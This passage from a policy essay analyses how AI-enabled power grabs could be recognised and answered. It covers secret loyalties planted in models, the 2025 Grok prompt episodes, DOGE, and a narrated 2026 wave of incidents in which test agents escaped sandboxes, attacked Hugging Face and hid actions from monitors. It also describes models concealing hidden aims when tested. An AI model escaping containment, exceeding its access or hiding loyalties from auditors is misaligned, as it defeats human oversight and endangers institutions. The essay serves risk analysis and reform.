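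Full recognition of an AI-enabled attempt would require agreement on what happened, whether the purpose was to seize power, who was behind it, and what part AI played. Reforms and prosecutions depend on different parts of this agreement. A rule that no single officer may command a drone fleet requires agreement that one officer's control of the drones proved dangerous, even if nobody can prove what he wanted. A conviction requires proof of who acted, what they did and what they intended, but the court may not need to examine how the planning software worked. A law requiring audits of models for secret loyalties depends heavily on agreement about the part AI played, since people won't audit for a danger they don't believe exists.

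The table gives a rough judgement of how hard each question would be for three kinds of attempt.

| | Open military attempt | Leader's self-coup | Secret loyalty in a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Obvious | Obvious, but in legal form | Known only to auditors |
| The purpose | Somewhat disputed | The main dispute | Hard to prove |
| Who was behind it | Probably known | Known | Hard to prove |
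| The part AI played | Easy to overlook | Easy to overlook | Obvious, but open to other explanations |

In an open military attempt, people would see armed drones around a parliament. The general in charge might claim that the drones were protecting it from terrorists, and some people would believe him for a few hours, as the policemen at the door of the Spanish parliament believed Tejero's men in 1981. Using AI would also let him claim that the drones had malfunctioned or that a foreign power had hacked them, which would sound quite plausible if the attempt failed because the drones stopped working.

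Witnesses would also be harder to find. Spanish investigators could question hundreds of men who had taken part, but a plotter with AI would need fewer helpers, so fewer people could describe the plan. The records of who gave each order might be more complete than any soldier's memory, but the plotter could control them.

A self-coup would look more like ordinary government. Forethought describes a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to give priority to presidential orders, with only minimal checks that it follows the law. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure from the president, allow the deployment. Everything happens in the open, and no single order is clearly the start of a seizure. If the president later tried and failed to use the system to cancel an election, the president's defenders could cite the courts' permission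 and say that the software had followed lawful instructions.

People often learn that a leader has gone too far because someone refuses to help, as Pence did in 2021. If obedient AI carried out the order instead, it would remove an obstacle to the leader and leave no one to tell the public about the order. Designers could partly make up for this by having government systems report to a court or a parliamentary committee any order they refuse.

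### Why a secret loyalty could pass as something else

Suppose auditors find that a model an army already uses has a hidden tendency to favour a company's chief executive. The company could offer at least three innocent explanations, each of which would sometimes be true.

A company whose model favoured its founder could call the tendency a bug. Training often produces behaviour that nobody intended, and engineers can't read a model's aims directly from the billions of numbers that make it up. The model might have learned to favour the founder from thousands of admiring articles. Auditors who saw only the model's answers could struggle to tell whether someone had planted the bias deliberately.

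The company could also blame an intruder. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to tamper with a model that an army is about to buy, and Forethought lists foreign adversaries and government officials among the possible culprits. An intruder might even make the model loyal to the chief executive, hoping to disgrace the company when someone found out.

Or the company could blame one employee, dismiss that person and announce new controls. Outsiders would struggle to learn whether the employee had acted alone. In the case Forethought fears most, there may be no employee to blame, because the executive has told an AI workforce to build the secret loyalty into the model. The only direct evidence could then be the record of that instruction, which the executive's company would hold.

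Depending on the explanation, the company would retrain the model, improve its security or tighten its staff rules, and the executive would keep control of the next model. A fourth possibility is that the model developed the hidden aim during training without anyone planting it, which would alarm researchers but clear the executive.

The model's behavior in different settings would help to tell these explanations apart. An accidental preference would probably appear in many kinds of ordinary conversation. A tendency that appears only in military settings, and that the model conceals when it seems to be undergoing a test, would be much harder to explain as the result of flattering articles. Even then, either the intruder or the employee could be responsible.

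### Grok's instructions in 2025

The 2025 changes to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are a small, real example of people arguing over why an AI system had begun to favour certain views, when only its owner could check. Nobody used Grok to try to take control of a state, and nobody has shown that it had a secret loyalty. Grok answers users on X, Musk's social network. Like other chatbots, it follows written instructions, called a system prompt, that users normally don't see.

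In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change.

On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Musk was born in South Africa and had made similar claims himself, so many people suspected he was behind it. The next day xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

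xAI did publish the prompts, and this proved useful within two months. In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Reporters could see that xAI had recently added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and they could see when xAI removed it. The company apologized and gave a broader explanation. It said that a code update separate from the underlying model had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

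Later that month users found that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, examined the prompt and found no instruction to do this. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

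Outsiders had no proof that any of these explanations was false. But according to two of them, a single employee was responsible, and only xAI had the records that could confirm this. The behaviour was easy to notice because Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about something else. A well-designed secret loyalty would stay hidden until it mattered. A written prompt is also the easiest part of a chatbot to inspect, since anybody who obtains it can read it, whereas a loyalty learned in training would not appear there.

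Grok 4's searches show that a model can defer to its owner on political questions when, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody had told it to. An auditor who found such behaviour in a military system could reasonably suspect a plot and be wrong.

### Partial power grabs and the "AI coup" of 2025

A partial power grab may offer no single moment to react to. In February 2025 Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and culture, published *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, an essay about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Trump created DOGE on his first day in office, and Musk was its public leader. Its staff quickly gained access to payment and personnel systems in several agencies, and officials talked of using AI to do civil servants' work.

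Salvaggio argued that the promise of efficient AI served as an excuse to remove those civil servants. Decisions that belonged to Congress and accountable officials would pass to whoever ran the software. On his account, the AI did not have to work well, because its supposed abilities were enough to justify the dismissals. In an AI-enabled seizure as Forethought describes it, by contrast, AI actually does the work of the people it replaces.

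The government gave a different account. Trump's order said that DOGE would modernize federal technology to make government more efficient and productive. White House officials told a court that Musk was an adviser with no authority to make decisions. Supporters argued that voters had elected Trump to run the executive branch, and that a president who changes how it works is doing his job.

Critics of the label could also argue that DOGE was not a coup in the ordinary sense, because the elected president had approved it and no one tried to replace him. DOGE met some of the Cline Center's criteria for a coup. It was organized, and somebody had clearly started it. If its target was Congress, which controls spending, the target also had real control over national policy. But it is doubtful that DOGE credibly threatened Congress's hold on power, and people disputed whether its methods were illegal.

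The courts gave mixed answers on that last point. In March 2025 a federal judge found that DOGE's part in closing the American foreign aid agency had probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court put his order on hold within two weeks. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued. Judges were deciding whether particular acts were lawful, which is a narrower question than whether anyone was seizing power.

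AI's role was also uncertain. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to identify contracts the veterans' department could cancel. The model sometimes valued contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. This fits Salvaggio's claim that bad AI could still influence decisions, but it could equally be an ordinary case of a rushed project and poor software.

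Some people feared that DOGE was a coup, but there is no date on which such a coup failed. Musk left in May 2025, and in November the head of the government's personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Those who feared a coup could say that courts and resistance had stopped it, or that it had achieved its aims. Others could say that an unpopular reform had run its course. Congress could not tell from any of these interpretations that it was time for reform.

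Legislators can set measurable limits in advance, so that starting a review doesn't depend on agreeing that someone attempted a coup. For example, they could require a vote before one office gains the power to change payments across several departments, or before an AI system replaces more than a set share of the staff who approve those payments. Crossing a limit would start a review even if everyone involved had good intentions.

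### False alarms

People might also come to believe in an AI-enabled attempt that never happened. An auditor could mistake a training quirk for a plot, or a leader could invent a plot to get rid of a rival. Governments have invented coup plots before, and prosecutors can suspect the wrong people, as Turkey's did in the ByLock cases.

Even when a test is run honestly, most of its alarms can be false if real cases are rare. Suppose governments use 1,000 AI models, one of which has a planted loyalty, and an audit catches 90% of planted loyalties but also wrongly flags 2% of models without one. On average, the audit would flag about 20 models without a planted loyalty and 0.9 with one, so a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of having one.

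A second audit with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged models, would raise that to about 67% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They might not be, since the same quirk could mislead two teams that used the same method or the same AI assistant. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why one alarming test result should be followed by more tests before anyone is arrested.

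The harm from a false alarm depends on how officials respond. They could disconnect a suspect model for a week on fairly weak evidence if they had a replacement from another supplier. Prosecuting an executive or nationalizing a company should require much stronger evidence. An army that relied on one model for everything would have a harder choice, because even a brief suspension could leave it defenceless, and its commanders would be tempted to dismiss the warning.

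Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to believe a true one. But agencies that waited for certainty before raising an alarm would miss many real plots. Agencies could reduce the harm from false alarms by publishing how often past alarms were wrong, so that the public treated a first report as a reason to look further.

### Evidence that could settle a dispute

Logs could show who gave an order and when. In the Grok case, a change log that xAI could not edit, with a copy held outside the company, could have shown which account altered the prompt at 3:15 a.m., but perhaps not who had asked the account's owner to do it. Logs of conversations with AI systems could be more revealing, because an executive who relied on AI to plant a loyalty in a model would have had to tell it what he wanted.

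Audits are better at showing what a model does than where the behaviour came from. If the company had saved copies of the model at several points in training, auditors could test each one to learn when a suspicious behaviour first appeared, then examine the data and instructions added around that time. This could rule out an intruder who arrived later, or show that the behaviour came from an earlier model that had helped to produce the training data. The company would also need to have kept records of the data and instructions, and the auditors would need to be free to publish what they found.

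An independent inquiry can combine technical findings with testimony and compel reluctant witnesses to answer. Outside investigators have already done some of this by reading AI agents' messages after one of the 2026 incidents. But to establish intent, investigators would need access to emails, bank records and witnesses as well as to the model.

The January 6 committee heard from many witnesses, including members of Trump's own staff, and it still failed to persuade most Republicans. Its membership may have been part of the reason. Pelosi refused two of the Republican leader's nominees, he then withdrew the others, and the only two Republicans on the committee were already critics of Trump. A more balanced committee might have been more credible, or its members might have blocked one another until the inquiry collapsed.

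The Spanish trial of 1982 did better with the people who most needed convincing. Its judges and many of its observers came from the armed forces, so officers who sympathized with the coup couldn't easily say outsiders had made up the evidence. After an AI-enabled attempt, investigators could let the suspect's party, army or company send its own experts to watch the tests and check the logs, but give it no power to stop the inquiry.

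Investigators of an AI-enabled attempt could publish a provisional judgement within days, before they had answered every question, and revise it later, as the Cline Center did. For example, they might confirm that a model had a hidden trigger while saying they did not yet know who put it there. Lawmakers could then suspend the model without first deciding who was guilty.

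## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own, and in Australia agents got into government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. These were not power grabs, because nobody was using the agents to take control of a state. But they are the best evidence so far of how institutions respond to an alarming AI event that stops short of catastrophe.

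OpenAI itself called the July breach a "warning shot", according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The breach meets several of the eight criteria for a useful warning shot, since it was sudden and hard to attribute to anything but AI. But much of what governments did after the breach had begun before it.

### Plans that came before the breach

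On June 1 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable AI models before their public release. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, already had a joint draft law, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

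On July 6, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, Illinois enacted a law requiring safety audits. Recent breaches by AI agents can't explain that law, because nobody outside the companies knew of them when the governor signed it, although the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that they helped to prompt a wave of state laws that includes it. On August 2 the European Union gained powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, on a timetable it had set in 2024.

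The White House also met the largest AI companies on August 4 to settle how it would regulate advanced models. The meeting came soon after the breach, but it continued the work of the June order. The government kept the resulting framework private, and smaller AI companies complained, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

In Kingdon's terms, specialists had spent months working on solutions before July, and the breach drew public attention to them. Their drafts also shaped the response, since nearly all dealt with unsafe models and few with the people who control those models.

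### The pauses in training

OpenAI reacted fastest. Immediately after the breach, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume only after checking it. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run, which began ten days later, was still on hold.

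In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's existing safety rules required extra precautions for such a model, so it would probably have slowed down somewhat even without the breach.

Some of the changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

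These safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, resuming on October 1 after 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed.

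The *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within users' limits in internal tests. This may be the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable, because a delayed product costs more than a two-week pause in training. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

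No law required the pauses, which shows that a company can be cautious without waiting for Congress. But the executives who ordered them could also end them, so such pauses offer little protection if one of those executives is plotting a power grab.

### Outside investigators

OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate the breach. They initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident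 or hard to understand.

Investigators of an AI-enabled power grab would face the same problem, and might also have to worry that the AI helping them shared the suspect model's loyalty.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the nonprofits it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

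On September 12 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On November 16 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, Transluce will have six weeks, and METR will focus at first on a single large training run.

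The terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo talks to, and METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

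The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement because OpenAI accepted it voluntarily, but points out that no group will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the breach, and the stated reason for firing them was improper sharing of information with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage employees from speaking to evaluators, and an investigation of an executive would depend on employees who are willing to speak.

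### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use,
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work,
3. an independent external auditor,
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports.

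Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Joe Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from a similar group of companies in 2023.

The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI presented its November assessments partly as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some effect before any deadline passed.

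In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days, until around the beginning of February, to recommend how the federal government should oversee AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He favours a formal process for reporting incidents and is considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One reason he gave was that Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. The incident did no great damage, but it involved the government's own systems. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards.

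The accord creates an antitrust risk because it commits competing companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over claims that AI companies coordinated to slow development. If courts agreed with them, companies might become less willing to pause together after a future incident.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects the growing pressure from federal agencies with the breaches. But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents may have broadened or sped up an investigation that would have happened anyway. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned that large companies could use safety concerns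 to obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. Such rules would leave the best AI in fewer hands, which Forethought thinks could make a coup easier.

The incidents may also have encouraged talks with China. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help if one country's AI agents entered the other's systems by accident, but it gives neither government any say over how the other's leaders use AI at home.

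### Congress

Congress asked questions quickly but passed no law on AI agents in the first months after the breach. On September 10, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democratic senators also demanded answers. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would let China take the lead. Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

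In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had drafted with Obernolte. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes. About two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to investigate future AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them.

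Other bills would require independent testing or make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would survive. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

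Trump could veto a strong bill. If all members voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they might need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have already proposed ways to slow AI development, so an override isn't impossible.

It is hard to tell how much of this interest in AI comes from the rogue agents. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but many of them may have had jobs or data centres in mind. The Hugging Face breach also competed for attention with a scandal at Nvidia, the chipmaker. By December that scandal was driving the most immediate push for new legislation, which concerned chip exports to China.

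The lack of a law by early December does not show that Congress ignored the warning. South Korea took seven months to amend its Martial Law Act, and the United States took almost two years to replace the Electoral Count Act. But those reforms fixed known procedures, while lawmakers dealing with AI agents still have to decide what to regulate.

### California

California acted against OpenAI under laws it already had. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation by early September, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning it harmed a large part of the community. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims.

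The court orders Bonta is seeking may matter more than the fines. He wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though the court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would have more effect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, is seeking a similar order in a separate suit, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit".

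Bonta could also rely on an earlier agreement. In 2025 he approved OpenAI's restructuring on binding conditions, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Like Spain's appeal law of November 1980, the agreement was in force before anyone knew how it would be needed. It did not prevent the breach, but it strengthened the state's position afterwards.

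California also passed laws in the autumn that create a process for approving AI auditors. These laws may matter more than the lawsuit, because Illinois and the accord both call for audits, and the quality of an audit depends on who carries it out.

### Which measures could restrain leaders

The table sorts the main measures by whether anyone can enforce them. The last two columns are rough judgements.

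| Measure | Binding? | Caused by the incidents? | Limits on leaders' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Yes | No | Company leaders, indirectly |
| EU enforcement powers | Yes | No | Company leaders, indirectly |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | No | Mostly | None |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | No | Mostly | Company leaders, slightly |
| White House accord | No | Partly | Company leaders, slightly |
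| FTC investigation | Companies must answer | Partly | None so far |
| California's auditor laws | Yes | Unclear | Company leaders, indirectly |
| California's lawsuit | If the state wins | Yes | None |
| US-China dialogue | No | Unclear | None |
| Mandatory incident reports | Not yet law | Partly | Company leaders, indirectly |

Most of the laws that already bind AI companies were planned before the breach, and most of the measures it clearly prompted are voluntary. The main exception is California's lawsuit, which relies on older laws. This may change if the next Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill.

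Hardly any of the measures deal with a leader who misuses AI, because the incidents involved agents that did things nobody had asked them to do. The accord's controls are meant to ensure that models do not enter other systems "in unexpected ways", but an executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model would expect its behaviour. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that secretly served the head of the company might pass, because it would be doing what its developer intended.

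Better control over agents may even help a plotter. An agent that reliably stays within its owner's limits is safer for companies like Hugging Face, but it is also more useful to an owner with bad aims. A shutdown switch could also help a plotter. If a company could switch off AI systems that an army depended on, its chief executive would gain power over the army.

Some of the measures could still catch a disloyal executive by accident. An auditor looking for ordinary faults might notice strange training data, and an incident report might reveal that a model had received unusual instructions. The accord's independent board committee is best placed to do this, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. But boards can give way under pressure. On November 17 Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Huang, who had resigned over the scandal. It reinstated him within a week, after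 Trump and Vance pressed its directors.

Trahan's proposed audits have the best chance of catching a secret loyalty, because auditors would examine the stage where AI systems help build their successors. To catch one, the audits would have to cover what the company's leaders asked the AI to do, as well as whether it did its work safely.

None of the measures limits what a president could do with AI. The June order lets the executive branch see new models before the public does, and the Super Intelligence Force reports to the president. Both could help the government spot a dangerous company, but neither gives Congress or the courts a way to check how the government uses what it learns. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and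 accountability". The advisers could interpret the third subject to include who may give orders to government AI.

The most direct challenge to the government's own use of AI comes from Democrats who were already worried about surveillance. In November, 27 House Democrats asked 12 technology contractors how the Department of Homeland Security uses their products (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Their party will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and its members have a strong motive to limit the powers of a president they oppose. They have less reason to support limits that would outlast his term and bind a Democratic president.

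## Whether reform would arrive before the next attempt

Spain's main reform came after two more plots. The authorities uncovered one in June 1981 and another in October 1982, four and twenty months after the capture of parliament. The law that settled who directed the armed forces came only in January 1984, and until then the country relied on officials finding the plotters in time. The United States and South Korea passed their main reforms before anyone tried again.

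The danger of a delay in reform depends partly on how often people try to seize power. If attempts come at random, the chance of at least one during a delay of d months is 1 − e^(−d/g), where g is the average gap between attempts in months. Spain had five known plots or attempts between November 1978 and October 1982, or about one a year. At that rate, the chance of another attempt is 44% during a seven-month delay and 86% during a 24-month delay. In a country with one attempt every 20 years, the chances are about 3% and 10%. AI could raise a stable country's rate towards Spain's by making it possible for more people to try.

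Plotters could also have much better tools by the time legislators had finished.

### Six doublings in two years

METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt them, and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By 2026 the usual estimate of the doubling time was about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information. According to that report, the doubling time is 3.6 months,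 and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every t months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/t) over a delay of d months. The Electoral Count Reform Act became law about 24 months after the attack on the Capitol. If the doubling time is four months, task length would grow by a factor of 64 over the same delay. AI systems that could do a week's work when an attempt failed would be succeeded by systems that could do 64 weeks' work when the reform became law.

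| Reform | Delay after the attempt | Growth at 7 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's martial law amendment | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 3.8 times |
| The American Electoral Count Reform Act | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | About 100 times |
| Spain's defence law of 1984 | 34 months | 29 times | About 360 times | About 700 times |

Leaders who want more power for themselves usually move faster than legislatures that want to restrain them, because a legislature has to find a majority first. Turkey's government declared a state of emergency five days after the 2016 coup attempt, and Siaka Stevens proposed his new paramilitary force in Sierra Leone eleven days after the attack on his home.

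### What the calculation leaves out

The factor of 64 rests on measurements that become less certain as AI improves. METR warned in 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite took people eight hours or longer. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

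Errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks could also inflate the results. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for them might cut the figures for the best models by about 30%, and could not rule out a cut of 60%. A 60% cut amounts to only 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress. But if the error grows as models improve, the true doubling time is longer than four months.

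Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. A METR note from January 2026 put task lengths for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for these tasks, and reported that one leading model could do only about two minutes' worth of coffee-making. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting points. A skill that is 40 to 100 times behind and improves at the same pace would reach today's level on METR's main tasks in 21 to 27 months, roughly as long as Congress took.

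Seizing power also takes judgement, such as guessing which colonel will waver. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The calculation is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could plan a coup. It is more relevant to how soon AI could hack a drone fleet or plant a secret loyalty in a model, because both are mostly the kind of technical work METR measures.

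Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter technical tasks in practice than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. Those tasks are at most a tenth as long as a working week. Still, the success rate doubled in about the time South Korea took to amend one law.

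Progress might also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

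The assessment led Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, to expect the full automation of AI research sooner than before. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he adds that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. If the doubling time fell to two months, there would be 12 doublings in 24 months, a 4,096-fold increase.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research. Each improvement would produce better AI researchers, who would produce further improvements, but new ideas would become harder to find. A number, r, describes the balance between these effects. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. Estimates from past AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research,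 the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, AI would advance as much during two years of debate in Congress as it does now in 20 years.

The evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, and a lack of computing power, data or time for long training runs could each slow progress. But even if a legislator rejects the tenfold figure, the problem remains, because a seven-month doubling time still gives about an elevenfold increase in 24 months.

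### How fast plotters learn

Better AI would also help defend the state, since auditors could use it to examine models and ministries could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Chan and colleagues think that risks and defences could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the July breach, without waiting for a law, but another model got onto the internet in September.

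Plotters can adapt faster than defences that need votes, purchases or trained staff. A plotter can revise a plan alone, using an AI system to search the trial transcripts and inquiry reports for what went wrong. Legislators could have the same system draft a bill overnight and still wait months for a committee to meet. Even without such help, Spain's plotters had added the royal palace to their targets by October 1982, while the case against the 1981 plotters was still going through the courts.

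Plotters can also read the bill and learn which route will close and roughly when, so anyone who hoped to use that route has a reason to act before the law takes effect. Haste might make the attempt clumsier, as the argument about impatient plotters suggests, but the attempt would also come while the state was still unprotected.

Failure sets plotters back because some go to prison and others lose the posts that made the attempt possible. Few other people can use what the plotters learned, because company executives don't command troops and generals can't train models. If the failed plotter was one of only two or three people in a position to try, the state may have years to respond before the next attempt. It has much less time if the attempt showed thousands of outsiders how to use a freely available model against the government.

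### No second chance

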